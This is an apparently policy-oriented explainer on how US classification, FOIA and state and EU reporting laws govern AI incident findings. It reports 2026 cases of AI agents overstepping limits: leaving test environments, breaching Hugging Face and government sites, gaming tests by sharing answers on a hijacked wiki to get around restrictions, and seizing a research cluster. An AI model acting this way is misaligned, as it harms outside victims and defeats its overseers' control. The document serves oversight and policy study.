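# When findings about frontier AI incidents are classified, and what public oversight loses

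## What is an AI incident finding, and what does classifying it mean?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI incident is an event in which an AI model caused harm, or acted outside its permitted limits in a way that could have. The company that built the model, the organisation that suffered the harm, a government agency, or more than one of them usually investigates afterwards. An incident finding is what the investigators establish, from the fact that the event happened to its technical cause. In the United States, a company then decides who else may read its own findings, and government officials decide who may read theirs. Officials sometimes classify findings, which restricts the information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Deciding who may read a finding is hard because one document may contain both a usable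 method of attack and the best available explanation of why the safeguards failed.

In an invented case, a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, inside a closed test environment. The agent gets out, reaches the internet and enters the network of a freight company, where it copies customer records until an engineer stops it nine hours later. The developer investigates and writes a forty-page report.

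Some of those pages hold the basic facts: that the incident happened, when, which model was running, who was affected and how badly. Others hold causal findings: why it happened, which safeguards failed and what the developer changed afterwards. Perhaps a technician had left a connection open for maintenance, and the alarm went to a mailbox that nobody read at weekends. The rest hold exploitable detail, which would help someone repeat the attack, defeat a test or identify an intelligence source. This includes the exact flaw in the freight company's software and the sequence of steps the agent took.

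The boundaries between these layers shift. Exploitable details can become harmless within weeks, because a flaw is no longer very useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Even the basic fact that a break-in happened can be sensitive. If only intelligence officers watching a foreign server noticed it, announcing it could reveal where they were watching.

### How officials classify information

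President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules for classification and is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government, confirmed this in August 2026 in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, and none of the notices it had listed by early November announced a replacement. Congress has left classification almost entirely to presidents, as Lauren Harper pointed out in September 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, so a president could rewrite most of the rules without a vote.

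An official may classify information for the first time only if four conditions are all met. The official must have the authority to classify it. The information must belong to the government in the sense the order defines. It must fall into one of eight categories. And its unauthorised disclosure must be reasonably likely to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe.

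The authority to make an original classification decision lies with the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. Nobody at an AI company has it. Most classified documents are classified derivatively, by someone applying an earlier decision. Anyone who summarises or paraphrases classified material must carry its markings into the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. Agencies also write classification guides, which list in advance the elements of a subject that staff must mark. For 2017, the last year with government-wide totals, ISOO counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The agencies' data were poor enough that ISOO then stopped publishing the totals. If a guide already covers the cyber capabilities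 of AI models, an analyst writing up the freight company case would routinely mark the relevant paragraphs as classified, and no senior official would need to consider that incident individually.

The eight categories, in section 1.4 of the order, are broad:

- military plans, weapons systems and operations
- information that foreign governments supplied in confidence
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
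- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security
- weapons of mass destruction

An AI break-in most naturally falls under the technology or vulnerabilities category. The foreign-government category could matter too. If Britain's AI Security Institute gave the US government a test result in confidence, American officials would presume that leaking it does damage.

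Because the categories are so wide, the damage test has to provide most of the restraint on classification. It also sets the level. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Damage here means harm to national defence or foreign relations, so a fall in the developer's share price does not count. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, and choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level. But outsiders cannot enforce these instructions in court. The official must mark the document with a reason for classifying it, but citing one of the eight categories is enough, and the description of the damage can be left out.

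If officials apply the test honestly, the results will be very different for each layer of a finding. Exploitable detail easily meets the test while the flaw is open. To classify a causal finding, such as that an alarm went to an unread mailbox, an official would have to describe how disclosing it would harm national defence. This is possible, since other developers may have the same weakness and an adversary might look for it, but it takes some argument. Basic facts should rarely meet the test, except in cases like the foreign server.

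Officials can act on these differences. The White House order requires them to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. If the classified part is small, they should, whenever practicable, move it into a separate addendum or prepare an unclassified version to circulate. If an agency had written the developer's forty pages, it could publish thirty-five of them and put the other five in a classified annex.

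Two other provisions, however, allow more secrecy. If the existence of a record is itself classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record, which withholds even the basic facts. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that itself meets the standard for classification. For example, a complete list of one model's break-ins, all already reported in newspapers, might qualify if it showed which defence the model reliably defeats.

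Classification is supposed to end on a date or at an event that the classifying official sets, based on how long the information will stay sensitive. An official who cannot settle on an earlier point uses ten years, or up to 25 if the sensitivity requires it. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an agency head exempts them. The permitted exemptions include current vulnerabilities of national security systems. Even after declassification, an agency may withhold records if another law allows it. For AI incidents, an event is the more useful option, because ten years is a very long time in a field where developers replace their leading models within months. An official could, for example, classify the freight company's flaw until the software's maker releases a fix.

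Section 1.7 contains the main protection against abuse. Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. "Organisation" covers an AI developer as well as a government department, so an agency that hid the mailbox story to save the developer from embarrassment would be breaking the rule. The weakness is that the ban depends on motive. Information that embarrasses an agency and also meets the four conditions may lawfully stay secret, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to the decision. An agency may also classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that it does so document by document and that the agency head, the deputy or a designated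 senior official takes part personally or directs the work.

People who already have access to the material can challenge its classification internally. An outsider can ask the agency to review a document for declassification and can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials whose rulings only the President can overturn. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals pending, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) traced over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines.

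Such a review covers only whether the information still meets the standard for secrecy, not whether the public's need for it is greater. The order lets an agency declassify information that still meets the standard when the public interest outweighs the damage, but only in "exceptional cases", and the agency's own head or senior official decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of "Properly Classified" Information* (2016) criticised the lack of any formal way to raise the question of public interest. This matters for AI incidents because causal findings are the ones whose disclosure is most likely to do real but modest harm to security and bring a large public benefit.

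To read a classified finding, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Under the order, a need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the information for a lawful governmental function. The freight company's head of security, a university researcher and an engineer at a rival developer do not obviously perform such a function. In an emergency, officials can share a finding with people who lack clearances, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

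### When a company's report is the government's to classify

The condition that matters most for private developers is that officials may classify only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. Ownership and production are fairly clear, but control is less so. The implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information.

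Suppose first that the developer pays its own staff to investigate the freight company incident and keeps the report on its own servers. Because no agency owns the report, asked for it or originated it, officials cannot classify it, however dangerous its contents. They can ask the developer to keep it secret, but the developer can refuse.

Now the developer volunteers a copy to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. The government now possesses the report, but under the definition above that does not amount to control, because no agency originated the information. An old NASA rule supports this reading but does not quite settle the matter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), NASA may examine proprietary information for possible classification when a company makes it available.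 If NASA accepts a company's proposal, it applies its usual classification criteria. If it rejects the proposal but thinks the information would deserve secrecy "if it were under Government jurisdiction", its staff should explain to the company why safeguarding would be appropriate, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive to give. That is advice, and it assumes that the rejected proposal is still outside government jurisdiction. The rule still read this way in a May 2025 copy of the Code. An agency could argue for a wider meaning of control, but the developer would have the better case, at least for its own original copy.

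The answer changes if the developer was running the agent for the Defense Department under a contract that requires a report on any incident. The developer then produced the report for the government, so the condition is met. The developer's staff still cannot classify the report. If they believe it needs classification, they must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The same procedure covers an agency's licensees and grantees, so it could one day apply to developers under a federal licensing scheme, though the order's other conditions would still have to be met.

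If CAISI tests the model, or an intelligence agency writes its own analysis of the break-in, the result is clearly government information from the start, and officials may classify it if the remaining conditions are met. Some testing is classified by design, including the cyber benchmarking that the White House ordered in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The developer's logs of the same nine hours still belong to the developer, so it can be free to publish its own account of an event even when the government's account is secret.

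In practice, the agency's classified analysis and the developer's own findings are hard to keep separate. Cleared staff at a developer may read the agency's analysis, and under the industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, contractor personnel who restate classified information must mark what they write to match. If the agency worked out why the alarm failed before the developer did, an engineer who had read that explanation could not simply put it in the company's public report. The developer would need to show that it reached the same conclusion from its own logs, preferably through people who had not seen the classified version. A company that wants to stay free to publish therefore has good reason to finish its own analysis of the cause before reading the agency's.

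Nuclear information is the one exception to the rule that information must belong to the government before it can be classified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Executive Order 13526 leaves such data to the Act. The data may be secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person created it and no official has seen it. It is unsettled how far the government can enforce this secrecy against private work. The government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. If a frontier model produced a workable weapon design during a test, the developer's record of the output could be Restricted Data while still on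 the developer's own servers. No equivalent rule covers findings about cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens.

### Secrecy without classification

Withholding means any decision not to publish a finding. Classification is one form of withholding, and an agency may still be able to refuse to release a finding it has not classified.

People usually test whether a finding can be withheld by requesting it under FOIA, the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records and lists the exemptions under which agencies may refuse. Exemption 1 covers national security information, but only if it is properly classified under the executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. ProPublica has compiled the statutes that agencies cited for this purpose in 2008 and 2009. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside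 the government, so it best fits a report that a developer volunteered to CAISI. Laws that require companies to report incidents may add their own confidentiality rules.

Each exemption applies independently, so declassifying a finding removes the first obstacle and leaves the others. Agencies must release declassified information only where no other law lets them withhold it. Under exemption 3, nobody has to identify damage to national security unless the particular statute requires it. The Pentagon proposed a law of this type in 2026. According to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026), it would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not classified. The Pentagon might then refuse to release an incident finding that no official could justify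 marking even Confidential.

FOIA does not cover the developer's own files, which the developer keeps private largely through contracts. It can have outside testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and it can ask the freight company to sign one as part of a settlement. These agreements bind only those who sign them, and anyone who breaks one usually risks a civil lawsuit, whereas leaking classified information can be a crime.

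Where no contract or reporting law applies, the developer can choose to publish all forty pages, a paragraph, or nothing. Classification, by contrast, comes with a named official, an end date, a list of forbidden motives and a route of appeal, though the appeal may be slow. None of these safeguards applies when a company keeps a finding to itself, even if it does so because the finding is embarrassing.

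## How did the public learn of the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Between May and August 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly went beyond the limits of their training and tests and acted on other people's computer systems. In most cases, a private company held the most complete findings. The public learned of some incidents within about a week and of others after three months or more.

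### The breach of Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the leading online repository of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and published most of the basic facts on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had told law enforcement but did not yet know which model was responsible.

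OpenAI supplied that fact five days later. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company found the agents' activity after a security alert on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and announced its role on July 21. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August that its staff learned they were responsible when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it already had. Hugging Face could not have identified the model on its own. OpenAI might have come forward even without Hugging Face's post, since its alert did not depend on it, but by then the breach was already public.

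The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that OpenAI's first statement did not cover what data the agents had reached, how long they had had access, or which software was vulnerable. Fuller answers came on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis, as Fortune (2026) reported.

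The most useful of the new findings concerned the weeks before the breach. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service since May. One team noticed some of this in late May, along with agents reaching the internet without permission. But when OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. They fixed the immediate problems and testing resumed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) lists these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Like the unread mailbox in the freight company example, this finding explains much about the cause but would be of very little use to an attacker. The public learned of it about three months after the first team noticed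 the problem.

Three outside reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that only one or two agents took part. The contrast is probably overstated, because OpenAI had spoken in July of two models, a single model can run as many agents at once, and Hugging Face had already described many thousands of separate actions.

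OpenAI limited the reviewers to the events of July 7 to 13. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that this excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This is reassuring about the week the reviewers studied, but the public must rely on OpenAI's own account of other events.

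### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. They made their first successful edit on May 24, according to the technology site tbreak, and for roughly two months shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The wiki's moderator began deleting their pages in June. The public found out on September 4, when Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

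The Reuters story was based on work by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who had been searching the internet in late August for unauthorised agent activity. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a wiki. Their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was indirect but fairly strong: about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, much of the traffic came from cloud servers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters story appeared. On September 5 the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

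It is still unclear when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity but had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Nolan reported that the company's public statement did not say when it had learned about the wiki. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report arrived. That date would show whether OpenAI told a regulator before coming under pressure from journalists.

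OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of misbehaviour, and that the episode resembled others it had already made public. The defence has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a dormant wiki full of agent posts does not fit neatly into any of the European Union's categories of serious incident. But the lack of a standard also left OpenAI free to disclose the episode.

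Once they knew what to look for, volunteers were finding more sites within a week, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A later Reuters story by Satter and Seetharaman listed some of them, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, two Polish tech workers' personal websites, and an old hobbyist site about text editors. None of the owners replied to Reuters. Hugging Face had staff and software monitoring for intruders, but someone who runs a hobby site usually has neither and could easily miss an incident.

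### Government systems in three countries

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and into nonpublic areas of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, the agent reached nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, but officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

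On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) named two websites of the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI said that the agents had taken only public information and that it had found no sign of a compromise at the SEC.

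Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, announced a more troubling case on the same day. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) gave the details on September 30. On June 17, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site that holds civil rights data on schools, including a rudimentary hacking attempt that failed. Transluce told the department 100 days later, on September 25, and the department said it had seen no effect on its systems.

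Transluce worked without access to OpenAI's records, using traces that the agents had left in a Portuguese web archive and a public web-scanning service. More than 10,000 of the requests to the school data site carried a tag beginning with "oai", and the requested data matched a question in a public web-search benchmark. The agents had therefore probably set out to look up school statistics, and nobody had asked them to hack anything. The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning, so they could not establish why the agents had tried hacking, though the answer might be in OpenAI's logs.

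The traces pointed to similar behaviour elsewhere. Cable and colleagues described aggressive probing of websites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. They also found failed hacking attempts against Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9, but did not confidently attribute those to OpenAI. They found no instance in this material of an agent obtaining nonpublic information.

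Anthropic's agents had also contacted American authorities. In October the company disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but it found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Officials processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The model filed in May and again in August, which suggests that nobody had noticed the first batch. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

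### Security tests that reached real targets

Anthropic had disclosed earlier, in July, that its agents had left their test environments during cybersecurity testing. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents entered the networks of three firms. The best public explanation of what seems to be the same episode is *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, an outside evaluator that tests models for the leading developers. It discusses a problem that one of Irregular's customers first disclosed on July 30. Irregular does not name the customer, but the date and circumstances fit Anthropic.

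Irregular's staff had invented a company name for a test, and the name happened to match a real web domain. Because the test also had internet access, a few models attacked the real site, apparently believing that it was part of the exercise. Anyone who designs such tests can use this finding about the cause. Irregular also explained that several customers were involved and that their later announcements all referred to the same underlying problem, so counting each announcement as a new incident would overstate the total. It waited to publish until the relevant customers had commented. Irregular said that the affected parties had been told, but it did not name them.

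The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident that month. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test from July 25 to 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. AISI published its account with a technical report on August 4, according to Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026). The technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 instances across 122 attempts at the test and reports no known harm.

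AISI's written disclosure was quick and fairly open, but it declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the British government did not make its staff available either. In October, AISI published more about the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers had replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

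### How long disclosure took

The delays below run from the event to the public announcement unless the table gives another end point. Ranges appear where only the month is known.

| Incident | Date of event | Who found it, and who was told | Public learned | Delay | Layers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, which told law enforcement by July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role | Basic facts in July; causal findings and some exploitable detail by August 26 |
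| German wiki | From May 24 | Nightingale, in late August; OpenAI told the European Commission on an undisclosed date | September 4 | About 15 weeks | Basic facts; little about causes |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI told the Australian government in September | September at the earliest | 11–15 weeks to reach the government | Basic facts |
| US Department of Education site | June 17 | Transluce, which told the department on September 25 | September 25 | 100 days | Basic facts and records of the agents' requests; causes only inferred |
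| SEC and Census Bureau | Not given | OpenAI's internal review | September 25 | Unknown | Basic facts |
| Irregular's test | Not given | Irregular and a customer; affected parties also told | July 30 | Unknown | Basic facts without names; causal findings |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, which told the US government | Early October | 18–23 weeks for May; 4–10 weeks for August | Basic facts and the immediate cause |
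| False police tip | July | Anthropic, in late September; police told in early October | October | 9–14 weeks to reach the police | Basic facts |
| AISI test | July 25–28 | AISI's security team, on July 28 | August 4 | 7–10 days | Basic facts and a technical report in August; more on causes in October |

The two fastest disclosures came from a victim with good monitoring and from a public body. The cases that took longest to emerge were mostly ones where the developer had the best records and no victim had spoken up. The sample is small, and the delays have at least two causes. Anthropic took around two months to notice the false police tip and then told the police within a couple of weeks, so that delay came mostly from poor detection. If Reuters's sources are right about the wiki, OpenAI knew for weeks and chose to say nothing. Stricter disclosure rules would shorten delays caused by withholding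 information but do much less about those caused by poor detection. It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the Medicare portal delay without knowing when OpenAI first noticed the intrusion.

None of these accounts attributes a delay to classification.

### What Congress asked

Members of Congress sought more information by writing to the companies. Twenty-nine House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to OpenAI on August 10, and 22 wrote to Anthropic the same day. They asked both companies how the agents had escaped. They also asked OpenAI how it had monitored the agents and whether the agents had evaded its safety controls, and asked Anthropic what protocols it had since introduced. Casar separately told OpenAI he was concerned about the narrow scope of the METR review.

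After the wiki story broke, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. OpenAI may already have known about the wiki when they asked.

In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own inquiry. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its August report and of giving the outside reviewers too little to work with. He asked the company to provide, by October 1, internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. OpenAI responded to press questions by pointing to its investigation and published report. The Next Web reported that 15 states had demanded that evidence about the breach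 be preserved, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the think tank IAPS, proposed six questions about the breach for Congress to ask. OpenAI's August account answers only some of them. It identifies Hugging Face as the first to detect the breach, and it largely explains how long the agents were loose and why the safeguards failed. OpenAI did not say whether it had rules for escalating such incidents or whether staff followed them, only that it was still reviewing its processes. It said that it had quarantined the model mainly responsible, but its summary does not say whether anyone had been using that model for other work. It charted how often agents misbehaved during one training run but gave no comparable figure for its testing as a whole.

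Covino and colleagues also suggested questions for the industry. The most important were how many times in the past year a model used inside a company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Neither number appears in any of the company accounts above.

### The incidents nobody has disclosed

The public record does not show how common AI incidents are or what share of them becomes known. Irregular reported that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it did not publish the number of simulations, and the figure covers only one evaluator.

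The known cases are also unrepresentative. Nightingale and Transluce could find only agents that had left traces on public websites, and Hugging Face could report only what happened on its own systems. Outsiders cannot find an agent that stays inside its developer's network. The agents that attacked OpenAI's internal systems between July 13 and 19 eventually gained full control of a research cluster, and the public knows this only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

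Comparing companies by their known incidents is risky. OpenAI's agents dominate the list of known incidents. They may have misbehaved more, but they also wrote on public sites where volunteers could find them, and the Hugging Face breach led many people to examine OpenAI closely. A developer with no published incidents may have safer models, poor monitoring, or a policy of not disclosing incidents.

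A trend is equally hard to infer from the dates. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. The burst of announcements in the autumn came largely from people reviewing old logs, so it is weak evidence of how often agents were misbehaving at that time.

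## What must AI companies report, and who may read the reports?

The companies that disclosed AI incidents in 2026 mostly did so voluntarily. No US federal law generally requires an AI developer to report dangerous model behaviour, as Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Publicly traded companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. In the freight company case, customers might therefore get a letter about their records, but neither company would have to explain how the agent escaped. If the agent had escaped without accessing anything, the developer might have had no clear duty to tell anyone.

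California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed rules aimed at the most capable models.

### The three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

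- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

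A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

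The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete the form without naming the victim or explaining which safeguards failed. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to.

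Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

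New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one after they have good reason to believe it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. The first aggregated report is due in 2028.

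The Illinois law, SB 315, also starts on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Developers will have 72 hours to report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, as Illinois Senate Democrats confirmed when the governor signed the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, uses the same four triggers, exempts the reports from the state's freedom of information law, and calls for an aggregated report by 2029. It also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the audit. The public might learn from an audit whether a company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but not necessarily what happened in any particular incident.

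If Congress creates a similar federal duty, officials in California and New York may let developers comply with that instead. New York would still get a copy of every report, but California's statute doesn't require copies, so its officials could lose reports they are now entitled to receive.

### The Hugging Face breach under California law

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. The Hugging Face breach suggests that the law may produce little such evidence. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach. Three of the law's reporting triggers require actual injury or harm on a very large scale, which the breach did not cause. OpenAI would therefore have had to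 report it only if it met every part of the remaining trigger, which covers deception.

It probably met one part, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and the agents attacked a real company outside it. In July it was less clear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since they might have used every available route without hiding anything. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

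They were writing before the fuller accounts of August. The agents' unauthorised message board and their later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster strengthen the case for reporting, especially since the statute lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe. But a compromised cluster is still far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The statute probably did not require OpenAI to report, though a regulator could reasonably disagree.

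The developer makes this judgement first, and outsiders cannot check it by requesting the report. Even if OpenAI did file a report with California's officials, the minimum required report would have contained less information than the company made public on July 21.

Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that SB 53 requires answers too early. The duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer and whether the risk has grown, but establishing either often takes an investigation. They want developers to report surprising behaviour and failed safeguards before anyone is hurt, and officials to have the power to demand details.

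### What the EU requires

European law has a lower threshold. By July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's duty applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Act, a single death counts as serious, as do serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

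The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

| Kind of incident | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
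| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies that sign the code update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They are also expected to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any failure of their safeguards. The AI Office should therefore receive findings about what caused the incident, which the American states do not require.

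OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The breach fits the code's cybersecurity category well. But other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely reason is that the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and one of the two models in the breach was unreleased.

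The Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company must report it. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

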